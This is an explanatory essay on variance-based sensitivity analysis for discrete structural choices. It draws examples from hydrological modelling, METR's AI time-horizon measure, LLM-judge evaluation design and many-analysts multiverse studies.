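In the invented scoring process, the threshold accounts for all of the variance within the graded rule, but its indices across both rules are 0.3 and 0.6. The graded rule, treated as an option, has the same indices because the threshold is its only parameter. Exact match has an index of zero because it has no parameters, even though choosing it lowers the average score by 4 points. The scoring process as a whole has an index of 1. Only the trigger's indices, 0.4 and 0.7, measure the choice of rule by itself.

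Mai and colleagues checked their method on two artificial functions whose indices they could derive exactly. Each function multiplies two processes and adds a third. The processes have two, three and two options, giving 12 models with seven parameters among them. In one function every parameter belongs to a single option, and in the other some parameters appear in several processes. Their method converged to the exact values for both functions, while the discrete value method did so only for the one without shared parameters. With shared parameters, the discrete value method badly underestimated one process's index, even with more runs, because another process's value kept overwriting the value that the algorithm was supposed to change.

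The exact first-order indices of the three processes with shared parameters are 0.61, 0.61 and 0.06, which add up to 1.29. The sum can exceed 1 because these groups overlap, so a shared parameter counts more than once. Mai and colleagues intended this, but it makes such indices unsuitable for a pie chart.

Their real-world case was the Salmon River in British Columbia, which drains 4,230 square kilometres of mostly forested land. They simulated 20 years of daily streamflow with Raven, a modelling framework that lets users combine formulas from different hydrological models. Five processes had two or three options each, which gives 108 possible structures with 35 parameters.

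| Processes | Options for each process | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Potential melt, rain–snow partitioning, precipitation correction | 1, 1, 1 | 42.1% |
| Quickflow, snow balance | 3, 3 | 38.5% |
| Infiltration, evaporation, percolation | 3, 2, 1 | 19.2% |
| Baseflow, two routing steps | 2, 1, 1 | 0.2% |

The shares add up to exactly 100%, but total-effect indices of interacting processes would not, so the shares are probably rescaled and best read as relative sizes. Each process in the most influential group had only one formula, so the group's 42.1% share came entirely from parameters. A large process index therefore doesn't show that the choice of formula matters.

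The indices of single options are just as easy to misread. One snow formula had an index of zero because it had no parameters, although the variables that controlled the mixture of snow formulas had high indices. The three infiltration formulas had about equal indices, which means that their parameters change the streamflow by similar amounts. The formulas could still produce different streamflow on average, so the equal indices don't support Mai and colleagues' conclusion that the choice among them will not affect the model's performance.

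### Blending options instead of choosing one

Mai and colleagues gave each formula a random weight between 0 and 1, with the weights for a process adding up to 1, instead of using a trigger to choose one formula per run. At every time step, Raven averaged the formulas' results using these weights. This turns the 108 structures into a continuum whose corners are the original structures, where one formula for each process has all the weight. A random draw practically never lands on a corner. For a process with three formulas, a given formula gets more than 90% of the weight in only 1% of draws.

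The difference can change the conclusions. If we blend the two scoring rules with a weight w that is uniform between 0 and 1, the score becomes

Y = (1 − w) × 60 + w × (64 + 6u)

| | Choosing a rule | Blending the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 10 | 5.3 |
| Rule or weight: S_i, S_Ti | 0.40, 0.70 | 0.25, 0.44 |
| Threshold: S_i, S_Ti | 0.30, 0.60 | 0.56, 0.75 |

The variance falls by almost half because most blends lie between the extremes. The rule matters more than the threshold when the evaluator must choose one rule, but less when the evaluator mixes rules. Both columns are correct, but an evaluator who will report a score under one rule needs the column for choosing.

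Blending makes sense when someone might use the blend. Evaluators can average the scores from several judges, and a panel that gives one judge 70% of the weight and another 30% is a reasonable grading procedure, so the weight is a real parameter. Prompt templates can't be blended this way, because no prompt is 70% one wording and 30% another. An evaluator can run both templates and average the scores, but the average doesn't describe any prompt the model received. It also hides the difference between the templates, which the analysis was supposed to measure.

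The main argument for blending is that it needs fewer model runs. Under the usual rule of 1,000 × (number of factors + 2) runs, Mai and colleagues needed 13,000 runs to analyse the parameters of the blended test function, compared with 72,000 to analyse the 12 models separately. For the Salmon River, the figures were 45,000 and about 3.26 million. These are reductions of 81.9% and 98.6%, but the separate analyses have a different purpose, which is to find which parameter matters within each model. Most of the reduction comes from varying structure and parameters together, which a trigger also does. With one trigger per process, the same rule gives 12,000 runs for the test function and 42,000 for the river, although the estimates might be less precise. For judges, blending could even require more grading, since every judge on the panel has to grade every answer.

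### An AI measure with both kinds of input

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, summarises the ability of AI models in a single number, the time horizon. A 50% time horizon of one hour means that the AI succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person one hour. METR has 228 tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to each AI's success rate:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (log h − log t)))

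Here t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. The form of this curve is a structural choice, and so is METR's decision to give less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. The human times are uncertain numbers. They come from timed attempts by software engineers where possible, but Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that an expert supplied the value for 29% of the tasks.

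METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests all three inputs. The inputs matter most for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, about 12 hours, and so was closest to the limit of the available tasks. Reasonable alternative curves changed its 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Dropping the family weighting changed horizons by less than 10%.

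The form of the curve matters so much because the same two parameters have to fit both the easiest and the hardest tasks. METR replaced the results for tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores and refitted the curve. The new results were strictly better, yet the AI's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because occasional failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the curve and moving the 50% point to longer tasks. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) describes a related problem in which better performance on tasks at the 20% horizon can lower the 80% horizon.

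The human times are very noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. The longest tasks on the list are therefore probably overestimates. To correct for this, METR added extra noise in increasing amounts, recorded how the horizon changed, and extrapolated backwards to zero noise. The effect depended on the curve:

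| 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | No noise correction | Noise correction |
|---|---|---|
| Separate slope for each AI | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min |
| One slope for all AIs | about 8 h 21 min | 7 h 51 min |

The choice of slope changes the horizon by more than three and a half hours without the correction, but by only 13 minutes with it. METR does not report Sobol' indices, but they can be calculated from these four horizons by weighting them equally. The choice of slope accounts for 23% of the variance by itself, the correction for 47% and their interaction for 30%. As with the scoring rule and the threshold, the share attributed to structure depends on whether the interaction is included, and here it is either 23% or 53%.

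These percentages are only illustrative. The equal weights imply an even chance that the human times contain no noise, which METR's own estimates rule out. The correction is also very uncertain, since METR cannot exclude any reduction from 0% to 60% in the horizons of the leading AIs. A fuller analysis would need a distribution for the true human times. Adding random errors to the recorded times would not produce one, because the recorded times already contain errors. Adding more raises the 50% horizon on average, so the analysis would be centred on the wrong value.

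Nguyen and Fithian re-examined the form of the curve in October 2026 with data on 26 AIs. They replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve shared by all the AIs. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range are about equally hard for an AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Both of their new models did better than the straight-line version on task families left out of the fitting, under all 12 combinations of four accuracy scores and three task weightings.

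The new curves changed the estimates most for AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, in some cases moving them outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. Those intervals leave out this structural uncertainty because METR resamples the tasks and attempts but keeps the curve form fixed. For the strongest AIs, the new curves almost coincided with the old one. METR found that the curve form matters most for the strongest AI, but sensitivity to curve form depends on which curves are compared, and the two comparisons had different options. Nguyen and Fithian used one slope for all AIs in every version, whereas much of the variation METR found for Claude Opus 4.6 came from whether it had its own slope.

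Their work also contains a structural choice that exists in only one of the two new models. The simpler model still needs a rule for weighting the task families, whereas the other has a random effect for each family, which replaces that rule in the fitting. If an analyst gave the curve form one trigger and the weighting another, the two triggers would interact, for the same reason that the scoring rule and its threshold do.

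Forecasts of future horizons involve one more structural choice, the shape of the trend over time. Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four trend shapes that match existing data about equally well but disagree strongly about the future. A trigger that selects the trend shape would have a small index for the horizons of past AIs and possibly a very large one for a forecast several years ahead.

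## Unordered options and the weights given to them

A trigger variable selects options, such as judges, by number. Renumbering the judges does not change any Sobol' index, because the decomposition does not use their order or any distance between them.

### From integrals to sums of squares

For a continuous parameter such as a pass threshold, every average in the decomposition is an integral. For a discrete factor it is a weighted average. If option a of factor i has weight w_a, the overall mean and the variance due to the factor alone are

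f_0 = Σ w_a E(Y | X_i = a)

V_i = Σ w_a (E(Y | X_i = a) − f_0)²

where both sums run over the options.

On a full grid with equal weights, the calculation is the standard factorial analysis of variance. For each term, the analyst sums its squared values over all configurations. In the invented grid of eight scores, the sums of squares are 8 for the template, 128 for the judge, 32 for the scoring rule and 72 for the template-judge interaction, for a total of 240. The judge's first-order index is 128/240, or 0.53, and the template's total-effect index is (8 + 72)/240, or 0.33. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) obtains Sobol' indices this way from a balanced experiment, with no random sampling.

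A factor's sum of squares divided by the total is η², so a published η² from a balanced full grid is a first-order Sobol' index for the options in that study. Many papers instead report partial η², which divides the factor's sum of squares by that same sum plus the residual sum of squares. Partial η² is not a Sobol' index because its denominator leaves out the other factors, but a reader with the full table of sums of squares can convert it to η².

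Noise inflates η². The variance between estimated effects is, on average, the variance between the true effects plus the variance from estimation error (Gelman 2005, *Analysis of variance*). If three judges are equally lenient but each judge's average score has a standard error of 1 point, the averages will still differ, and an analyst who ignores the noise will attribute the differences to leniency.

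Significance tests don't rank factors either. Gelman analyses 18,000 internet connection times from a full grid of 45 sources, four destinations, two companies, 25 hours and two weeks, and finds almost every interaction statistically significant. The test relies on the mean square, which is 4.86 for the destination-week interaction and 1.70 for the source-hour interaction. But the source-hour interaction has a sum of squares of 1,793, against about 15 for destination-week, so its share of the variance is roughly 120 times as large.

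Some estimation methods need the options to have an order. One method derived from the Fourier method sorts the runs by the value of an input and looks for low-frequency variation in the output, so if the input were the choice of judge, the result would depend on the order in which the evaluator listed the judges. SA Toolbox's *Variance-based Sensitivity Analysis Methods*, a software guide, describes η² as usable for categories, because it needs only the average of each group.

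### The judges on the list and judges in general

Suppose three judges give average scores of 68, 74 and 80. The squared deviations from their mean are 36, 0 and 36. Dividing the sum by 3 gives 24, which is the variance among these three judges and the numerator of the Sobol' index.

An evaluator who wants to make a claim about judges in general has to treat the three as a sample and divide by 2 instead of 3. This raises the estimated variance by 50%, to 36. The correction is needed because the three judges lie closer, on average, to their own mean than to the unknown mean of all judges. The same correction doubles the variance for two options and adds 11% for ten.

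Generalizability theory takes the second view. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 for psychological tests, and *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, applies it to AI evaluation. The theory treats the items, judges and occasions in a study as a sample from the universe of those the evaluator might have used. A score is dependable if another sample would have given a similar score. Each source of variation has a variance component. The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between the models under test, so a higher value is better.

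Dividing each component by the sum of all components gives first-order Sobol' indices for options drawn at random from the universe. They can differ greatly from the indices for the options on the list. Gelman gives the standard formulas for estimating the components, and the eight-score grid produces these results:

| | Share among the eight scores | Estimated share in the universe |
|---|---|---|
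| Template | 0.03 | 0 |
| Judge | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Scoring rule | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Template-judge interaction | 0.30 | 0.62 |

The interaction's estimated variance rises from 9 to 36 because a 2-by-2 table contains only one independent piece of information about the interaction. If the judges are a random pair, an interaction of that size should by itself create a variance of about 18 between the two templates' averages. The observed variance is 2, so no evidence remains of an effect of the template alone. Estimates from two options per factor are nearly worthless, but the example shows that an evaluator needs the full table of terms to convert one kind of index into the other and cannot just change the divisor.

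The right treatment depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats items and prompt wordings as sampled, but judges and temperatures as fixed. Messing argues that evaluators usually choose judges on purpose and don't seek conclusions about a population of judges. He compares temperature to the dose of a drug.

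Prompt wordings are the clearest case for sampling, because the particular paraphrases don't matter and others would do as well. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) crosses 210 responses with three paraphrases of the scoring instruction. In an earlier pilot, the judge had scored 20 responses twice with the same wording and given identical scores. A bad judge could also achieve this apparently perfect reliability, and the result doesn't show how scores would vary with other wordings.

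*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) takes the idea further by treating three prompting strategies (a basic prompt, one that elicits step-by-step reasoning, and one modelled on supplying retrieved documents) as a sample of the strategies in common use. Gelman quotes the statistician Frank Yates as saying that deliberate selection does not change the formal analysis. That is true of the arithmetic, but a conclusion about all common strategies still requires these three to be typical of them. If someone picked the three for being different, they may vary more than a random three would.

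Gelman lists five incompatible definitions of "fixed" and "random" effects, and under one of them an effect can change from fixed to random when only the goal changes. He prefers to ask whether a conclusion concerns the existing options or new ones. In his internet data, the two companies are of interest in themselves, while the sources and destinations represent many others. NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction for test questions. In ExecutiveGov's summary, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar ones.

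The wider claim is much less precise. If judges' average scores follow a normal distribution, the three judges above give an estimated standard deviation of 6 points with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 38. Gelman's *Rejoinder to "Analysis of variance"* states that such variances are inherently hard to estimate even from five options.

Zaslavsky (2005) criticizes the narrower claim in *Discussion of "Analysis of variance"*, saying that people who care about a specific set of options usually want rankings and differences, and rarely a variance. His criticism is reasonable for three named judges, because an evaluator learns more from the values 68, 74 and 80 than from their variance of 24. The variance is useful mainly for comparing the judge with other factors.

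Readers also need to check the divisor, because the terminology doesn't determine it. Gelman divides by the number of options minus one even when he describes only the existing options, whereas Messing divides his fixed judge term by the full number, as a Sobol' index does. Messing's confidence intervals nevertheless allow for new judges, so they are wider than necessary when the target is only the panel in the study. He reports that in this case his 95% intervals contain the true value 99% to 100% of the time.

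### The same scores with different weights

So far both judges in the eight-score grid have had a weight of one half. Suppose instead that 90% of evaluators use the judge labelled +1. No score changes, but the indices do:

| Weight of judge +1 | Total variance | Template: S_i, S_Ti | Judge: S_i, S_Ti | Rule: S_i, S_Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.0 | 0.13, 0.35 | 0.39, 0.60 | 0.27, 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 30.0 | 0.03, 0.33 | 0.53, 0.83 | 0.13, 0.13 |
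| 0.9 | 24.6 | 0.47, 0.60 | 0.23, 0.37 | 0.16, 0.16 |

The template's effect is +8 points with judge +1 and −4 points with judge −1. When the judges have equal weights, these effects mostly cancel, averaging 2 points. When judge +1 has a weight of 0.9 and judge −1 has a weight of 0.1, they average 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 4 = 6.8 points, and the template's first-order index rises from 0.03 to 0.47. The judge's index falls from 0.53 to 0.23 because most runs now use the same judge.

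The scoring rule has no interactions and contributes 4 units of variance throughout. Its index still changes because the total variance in the denominator changes.

As long as every option keeps a weight above zero, changing the weights can't make a total-effect index of zero positive or create an interaction between two factors that had none.

### How a near-copy changes the weights

Evaluators can weight judges unevenly by accident, though few would deliberately give one a weight of 0.9. If someone adds a slightly updated version of judge +1 that gives the same scores, and all three judges get equal weights, judge +1 in effect has a weight of two thirds. The template's first-order index then rises from 0.03 to 0.13. If the addition is a near-copy of judge −1 instead, the template's effects cancel exactly and its index falls to 0. A developer could use this to make the template look harmless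 without altering any scores, but the total-effect index of 0.31 would show that the template affects them.

The obvious remedy is to group near-copies into a family and divide one weight among them, much as METR gives less weight to each task in a large family. The evaluator must then decide what counts as a copy. Similar average scores are weaker evidence than an item-by-item comparison of verdicts, because two judges can agree on average and disagree about most individual answers.

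Researchers face the same problem in multiverse analysis, which runs every reasonable version of a data analysis and reports all the results. Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, advise researchers looking for the sources of variation to measure how similar their pipelines are. Cantone and Tomaselli (2023), in *Theory and methods of the multiverse*, propose Hamming distance, the number of choices on which two pipelines differ. But Hamming distance would not show that one judge is a near-copy of another, because it counts any change of judge as one difference.

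### Where weights could come from

Equal weights are the usual default, and their advantage is that a reader can see the evaluator did not tune them. Cantone and Tomaselli describe a dispute among users of multiverse analysis. Some keep the weights equal for transparency, while others want to favour better models, for instance with a formula based on how well each fits the data, but such a formula can give a few models most of the weight. An evaluator could similarly weight judges by their agreement with human graders. Equal weights are still a choice, and they depend on how someone drew up the list, as the near-copies show.

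Weighting options by how often they are used is a natural alternative when the aim is to explain why published scores differ. If 60% of published results rely on one library's template, it gets a weight of 0.6. This weight measures popularity, much of which may come from software defaults. Cantone and Tomaselli warn against treating frequency as a sign of scientific merit. They argue that when many teams analyse the same data, a team is more likely to overlook an optional step than to add one by mistake, so simple analyses are overrepresented.

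Experts can supply weights where no usage data exist, for example for judges that evaluators are likely to adopt next year. If the experts disagree, it is sensible to report a range.

In *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, Hart and Gremaud (2018) note that analysts typically don't know the distributions of their inputs. Their method looks for the small change in the distributions that changes an index the most, then recalculates the indices by reweighting existing runs, with almost no extra computation. Their earlier paper, *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018), cites work in which changing the distributions altered the ranking of the inputs.

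Hart and Gremaud's method assumes continuous inputs, but reweighting is easier with a full grid because the same scores can be reused with any set of weights, although an option that was not run would need new scores. In the eight-score grid, the choice of judge has the highest first-order index when judge +1 has a weight between about 7% and 83%. An evaluator who is sure only that both judges are in common use can therefore still rank the choice of judge first.

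Leaving out one option at a time is a crude version of the same check, since it sets that option's weight to zero. In Messing's study of a safety benchmark, the terms that involved the judge made up 73% of the variance with all three judges and between 68% and 83% when he dropped any one of them. The share depends on the panel, but judges matter a great deal whichever one is left out.

### Are the indices arbitrary?

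An index is conditional on a question, and the weights depend on which question is asked. This is the usual reply to sceptics, who may object that an index measures only the evaluator's assumptions, not the pipeline, if it can go from 0.03 to 0.47 without a single new score. For example, "How much less would last year's published scores have varied if everyone had used the same template?" is a factual question, and the weights it requires are facts about last year. Someone who asks about next year's scores needs different weights and should expect a different answer. Similarly, the importance of rainfall in an engineer's flood model depends on the climate.

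The reply works only if the weights correspond to a question that someone wants answered. An engineer can look up how often it rains, but equal weights on five judges that a researcher happened to have access to may not correspond to any such question. In that case the sceptic is right about the exact value. The evaluator can still report what holds across all plausible weights, and publish the score of every configuration so that readers can apply their own weights.

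### Which options belong on the list

Leaving an option off the list gives it a weight of zero, so choosing the options is the first choice of weights. In generalizability theory, "admissible observations" are the measurements that an investigator would accept as interchangeable. Messing requires all prompt variants to measure the same thing, with the same task or rubric, inserted benchmark content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring mode. In his analysis of the benchmark MMLU, admitting one prompt that broke this rule by not requesting a letter would have raised the prompt-related share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

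By this standard, the three strategies in *Knowledge without Wisdom* don't belong to one factor, because one of them changes the level of reasoning. Messing would treat step-by-step reasoning as a separate factor, so a "prompt" share would measure different things in the two studies.

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, name three ways options can fail to be equivalent. Options may measure the concept with different validity or reliability, estimate different effects, or differ in precision. One study of teenagers' well-being used more than 15,000 shortened versions of its questionnaires. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that a single item from one 25-item questionnaire has a reliability of about 0.14, compared with 0.80 for the whole. A judge that agrees poorly with human graders has a similar defect, and giving it the same weight as a good judge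 mixes its errors into the measured effect of judge choice.

Including poor options also leaves few combinations that are fully justified. If five decisions have two options each and only one option per decision is justified, 1 of the 32 combinations is fully justified, or 3%. With three options per decision and still only one justified, the share is 0.4%. Del Giudice and Gangestad therefore sort decisions into those where the options are equivalent in principle, those where some are clearly better, and those where the equivalence is uncertain. They would exclude inferior options from the analysis and treat the results as exploratory in the uncertain cases.

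Short and colleagues add that an option can be defensible without being equivalent to the others. They call a pipeline defensible if a reviewer could accept it as the only one in a paper, and they apply this test to whole pipelines because two sound options can make a bad pair. Template B and the strict rule are such a pair in the invented example with two templates and two rules. Removing that combination leaves the grid incomplete, which makes the two factors dependent.

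Short and colleagues suggest basing these decisions on literature reviews, expert knowledge and crowdsourcing, then publicly registering the list before the analysis. The timing matters because, if an evaluator removes the judge that disagrees most, the remaining judges will always agree better than the full set did. Messing recommends starting with a broad set of plausible judges and comparing them with human labels where these exist, which gives a reason to remove a judge other than its disagreement with the rest.

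Which options to include also depends on the purpose of the analysis. An evaluator who wants to know how precisely a benchmark measures knowledge should exclude a template that cuts off answers. But if the goal is to find out why two published scores differ by 15 points, that template may be the reason, so it has to be included for as long as people use it.

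## Interactions between choices and how to credit them

In the eight-score grid, the interaction between the template and the judge accounts for 9 of the 30 units of variance, so there are two correct answers to how much variance the template causes. Fixing the template first removes 1 unit on average, while fixing it last, after the judge and the scoring rule, removes 10.

No calculation on the eight scores can show which factor the 9 units belong to. Suppose that template +1 produces long answers and judge −1 marks long answers down. One evaluator might blame the judge for disliking length and another might blame the template for encouraging it, but both have the same eight scores. Analysts can report the interaction separately, count it in full for both factors, or divide it between them:

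| | Template | Judge | Rule | Template-judge interaction | Sum (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate terms | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Total-effect indices | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.13 | in both factors | 1.30 |
| Shapley effects | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.13 | half to each | 1.00 |

### Keeping the interaction separate or counting it twice

The separate terms contain the most information. An evaluator can calculate the other two rows from them, whereas the Shapley effects alone would not show that the template and the judge interact. But fourteen factors have 16,383 terms, of which 14 describe single factors, 91 describe pairs and 16,278 describe larger combinations. The larger ones are also hard to explain. A three-way term, for example, measures how the interaction between two factors changes with a third.

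Total-effect indices give just one number per factor and show which factors the evaluator can ignore. But they don't divide the variance into separate shares, because their sum counts an interaction among five factors five times.

The double counting has one use. It lets an evaluator calculate the average number of factors per interaction, weighted by variance, from the two standard indices:

(Σ S_Ti − Σ S_i) / (1 − Σ S_i)

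In the grid, this ratio is (1.30 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 2. Every interaction has at least two factors, so an average of exactly 2 means that all the interactions are between pairs of factors.

### Dividing the interaction equally

Shapley effects apply a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings. Owen illustrates it with three people who would each earn 4 million Swiss francs alone. A and B would earn 9 million together, A and C 10 million, B and C 11 million, and all three 15 million. Under Shapley's rule, each person receives the average amount by which the team's earnings rise when they join, taken over every possible order of joining. A gets 4.5 million, B 5 million and C 5.5 million.

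In a pipeline, the factors correspond to the team members and the variance they explain corresponds to the team's earnings. The template adds 1 unit of variance when it comes before the judge and 10 when it comes after, an average of 5.5 out of 30, or 0.18. The judge adds 16 when it comes before the template and 25 when it comes after, an average of 20.5, or 0.68. The scoring rule adds 4 in every order. In the earlier example with a scoring rule and a threshold, structure accounted for 40% or 70% of the variance depending on the order, so its Shapley effect is the average, 55%.

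Owen proved in 2014 that when the factors are independent, this averaging divides each interaction equally among its members:

Sh_i = (V_i + ½ Σ V_ij + ⅓ Σ V_ijk + ...) / V(Y)

where the sums run over all the interactions that involve factor i. Song, Nelson and Staum (2016), in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, gave the measure its name. They favour it because first-order and total-effect indices may not add up to the total variance, and because they think neither deals adequately with interactions.

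Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, give the main argument for the equal split. Shapley's rule is the only one with these four properties:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Two factors that add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- A factor that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- If we add two sets of earnings together, each member's share is the sum of its shares in the two sets.

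Owen and Prieur also show that a factor's Shapley effect always lies between its first-order and total-effect indices. If factors interact only in pairs, it is the average of the two, so in the grid it adds no information beyond them.

### What an equal split assumes

The rule gives every order the same probability. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) points out that other probabilities would also produce shares that add up to the total, and quotes Shapley's description of his value as resting on "ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players". An evaluation team may well be organised in a way that makes some orders more likely than others. If it always chooses the template before the judge, the template gets 1 unit and the judge gets 25.

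An equal split can also miss how an interaction works. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) attributes a change in a single output rather than a variance, but the same problem arises. When x_1 and x_2 both rise from 0 to 1, the product x_1 × x_2² rises by 1, and an equal split credits each input with one half. If we increase both inputs gradually together and add up their contributions along the way, x_1 gets one third and x_2 gets two thirds, because x_2 is squared. This method can't be applied to templates and judges, because they have no intermediate values.

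A more practical weakness is that a Shapley effect does not measure the result of any action an evaluator can take. The grid has the same three Shapley effects as an additive pipeline in which the template contributes 5.5 units, the judge 20.5 and the rule 4. But settling the template first removes 5.5 units in the additive pipeline and only 1 in the grid. Rabitti and Borgonovo, in *A Shapley–Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*, observe that Shapley effects contain no information about the interactions themselves and propose a separate index for them.

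Shapley effects remain non-negative when the factors are dependent, which is a large part of their appeal, but they can then credit a factor that has no effect on the score. For example, if each template always ran with its own judge, the two factors would get equal shares even if only the judge affected the score. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) calls such credit undesirable.

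Shapley effects are a reasonable choice for an evaluator who wants a single column that adds up to 100%, provided that the other indices appear beside them. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024), an audit of choice experiments in which language models stand in for people, similarly reports each component's Shapley value along with the effect of the component alone and the effect of leaving it out.

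### Seventy-three teams and 2.7 million models

The most extensive test of these ideas on discrete choices comes from social science, where researchers use multiverse analysis to run every reasonable version of a data analysis. Sobol' indices can then divide the variance of the results. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, explains that the 2016 paper that introduced the term used the method mainly to criticise published results by showing that they could have come out differently. Others have since used it to persuade readers that a finding is robust, or to draw conclusions when they are unsure how to analyse the data.

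In a many-analysts study, researchers choose for themselves how to analyze the data. For *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues gave 73 teams the same survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams submitted 1,261 models and reached 89 conclusions, of which 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 were that it could not be tested with the data. Breznau and colleagues identified 166 decisions behind the models and examined how well the 107 made by at least three teams explained the numerical results. Research design explained 2.6% of the variance, and 95.2% remained unexplained even when the researchers' characteristics were included.

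In *Global Sensitivity Analysis Unveils the Hidden Universe of Uncertainty in Multiverse Studies* (2025), Saltelli, Lachi and colleagues, including Breznau, re-created the study on a computer. They represented the teams' choices by 14 triggers, among them the dependent variable, the control variables and the type of regression. They put the number of possible models at 2.7 million, although the options they list multiply to only about 690,000. They drew a quasi-random sample of 8,192 (2¹³) configurations from the possible models. The output was the estimated effect of immigration on policy support, averaged over the people in the survey.

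| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Choice of country alone | about 23% |
| Choice of dependent variable alone | about 7% |
| Four pairwise interactions | 18% |
| Three or more choices together | 52% |

Six triggers had no effect. One of them set both the type of regression and whether the standard errors were clustered. Clustering changes only the error bar around an estimate, so it could not have affected this output.

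The 52% is probably too high, because it is what remains after subtracting the other three rows, and Saltelli and colleagues show only the pairs whose contribution exceeded the approximation error. The eight triggers that had an effect form 28 pairs. If each of the 24 pairs not shown contributed 1%, together they would account for almost half of the 52%.

### Were single choices bound to fail?

Saltelli and colleagues go further than their figures support when they conclude that the original study "had no chance" of finding the key decisions because combinations of choices determined the results. In the re-created study, two single choices explain 30% of the variance, so a regression on single choices should explain about 30% in a balanced sample. The original study explained less than 5%, and interactions cannot account for that gap.

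Breznau and colleagues tested combinations drawn from 2,637 usable pairs of decisions in more than a million regressions, and none explained more than their main model. This contradicts the claim that their study searched almost entirely for the effects of single choices. With only 87 cases at the team level, they could include at most seven interactions at a time. They did not test interactions among three or more choices, so these could still have mattered.

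Unrecorded choices are another possible explanation. When a computer runs models from 14 known triggers, nothing else varies, so the triggers and their interactions explain all of the variance by construction. Real teams also make many decisions they don't record. Breznau and colleagues favour this explanation, and the re-creation cannot rule it out.

The best evidence for interactions may be in the original paper, where Breznau and colleagues simulated 2,304 models as a benchmark. They found that 23 decisions explained just over 16% of the variance, though Saltelli and colleagues give the figure as 12%. If the simulated models differed only in those decisions, and the regression counted each one separately, most of the remaining variance must have come from interactions.

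Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, makes a different objection, that the teams should have been expected to disagree because they were testing several hypotheses. They used six measures of policy support and at least two of immigration, for different countries and years. The re-creation strengthens his point, because the two choices with clear effects of their own, the country and the dependent variable, both change the question. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that broad variation remained after they adjusted for the measures used. They agree that more precise hypotheses might reduce the variation but say that nobody yet knows by how much.

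An AI evaluator can run into the same difficulty. If the benchmarks to choose from include one for coding and one for science, a large index for the choice of benchmark mostly shows that coding and science are different skills.

### Combinations that no analyst would choose

Independent triggers allow every combination of choices, including odd ones. Saltelli and colleagues removed variables that made the computation fail, but they do not report checking whether a researcher would defend each remaining model. They regard the wide coverage as an advantage. Their estimated effects ranged from −2 to 4, compared with −0.57 to 1.30 among the teams. Different units may explain part of the gap. Breznau and colleagues standardised the effects, while Saltelli and colleagues describe theirs in the units of each variable.

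Including combinations of choices that evaluators wouldn't use can create interactions that don't exist in practice. In the first invented example, three of the four combinations of template and scoring rule scored 78%, and template B with the strict rule scored 60%. On the full grid, the template, the rule and their interaction each account for a third of the variance. If no evaluator would use template B with the strict rule, every published score would be 78%, and the variance would be zero.

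Rohrer and colleagues describe a similar case, Katrin Auspurg's reanalysis of a published multiverse. She first specified exactly which quantity the models should estimate. Many of the models were then no longer justified, and those models had produced much of the variability.

Saltelli and colleagues have a reasonable reply for studies that have not started yet. Nobody knows in advance which combinations the teams will choose, and a few days on a laptop could show whether single choices are likely to explain much, whereas the original study took its participants about 3,138 hours. But to explain why the 73 teams disagreed, an analyst should weight the combinations by how often teams chose them.

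Jessica Hullman (2026) notes in the blog post *What a multiverse good for anyway?* that an AI agent can already build a multiverse from a published paper with little effort. The harder part is now deciding which versions belong in it, which still takes knowledge of the subject. Hullman sees no reason to expect researchers to agree on that choice more easily than on a single analysis.

### Reporting a score when interactions dominate

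An evaluator who finds large interactions can name the combinations responsible. In the eight-score grid this takes four averages:

| | Judge +1 | Judge −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Template +1 | 78 | 64 |
| Template −1 | 70 | 68 |

The table shows that the judges differ by 14 points with one template and by 2 with the other. A reader could not learn this from any of the indices.

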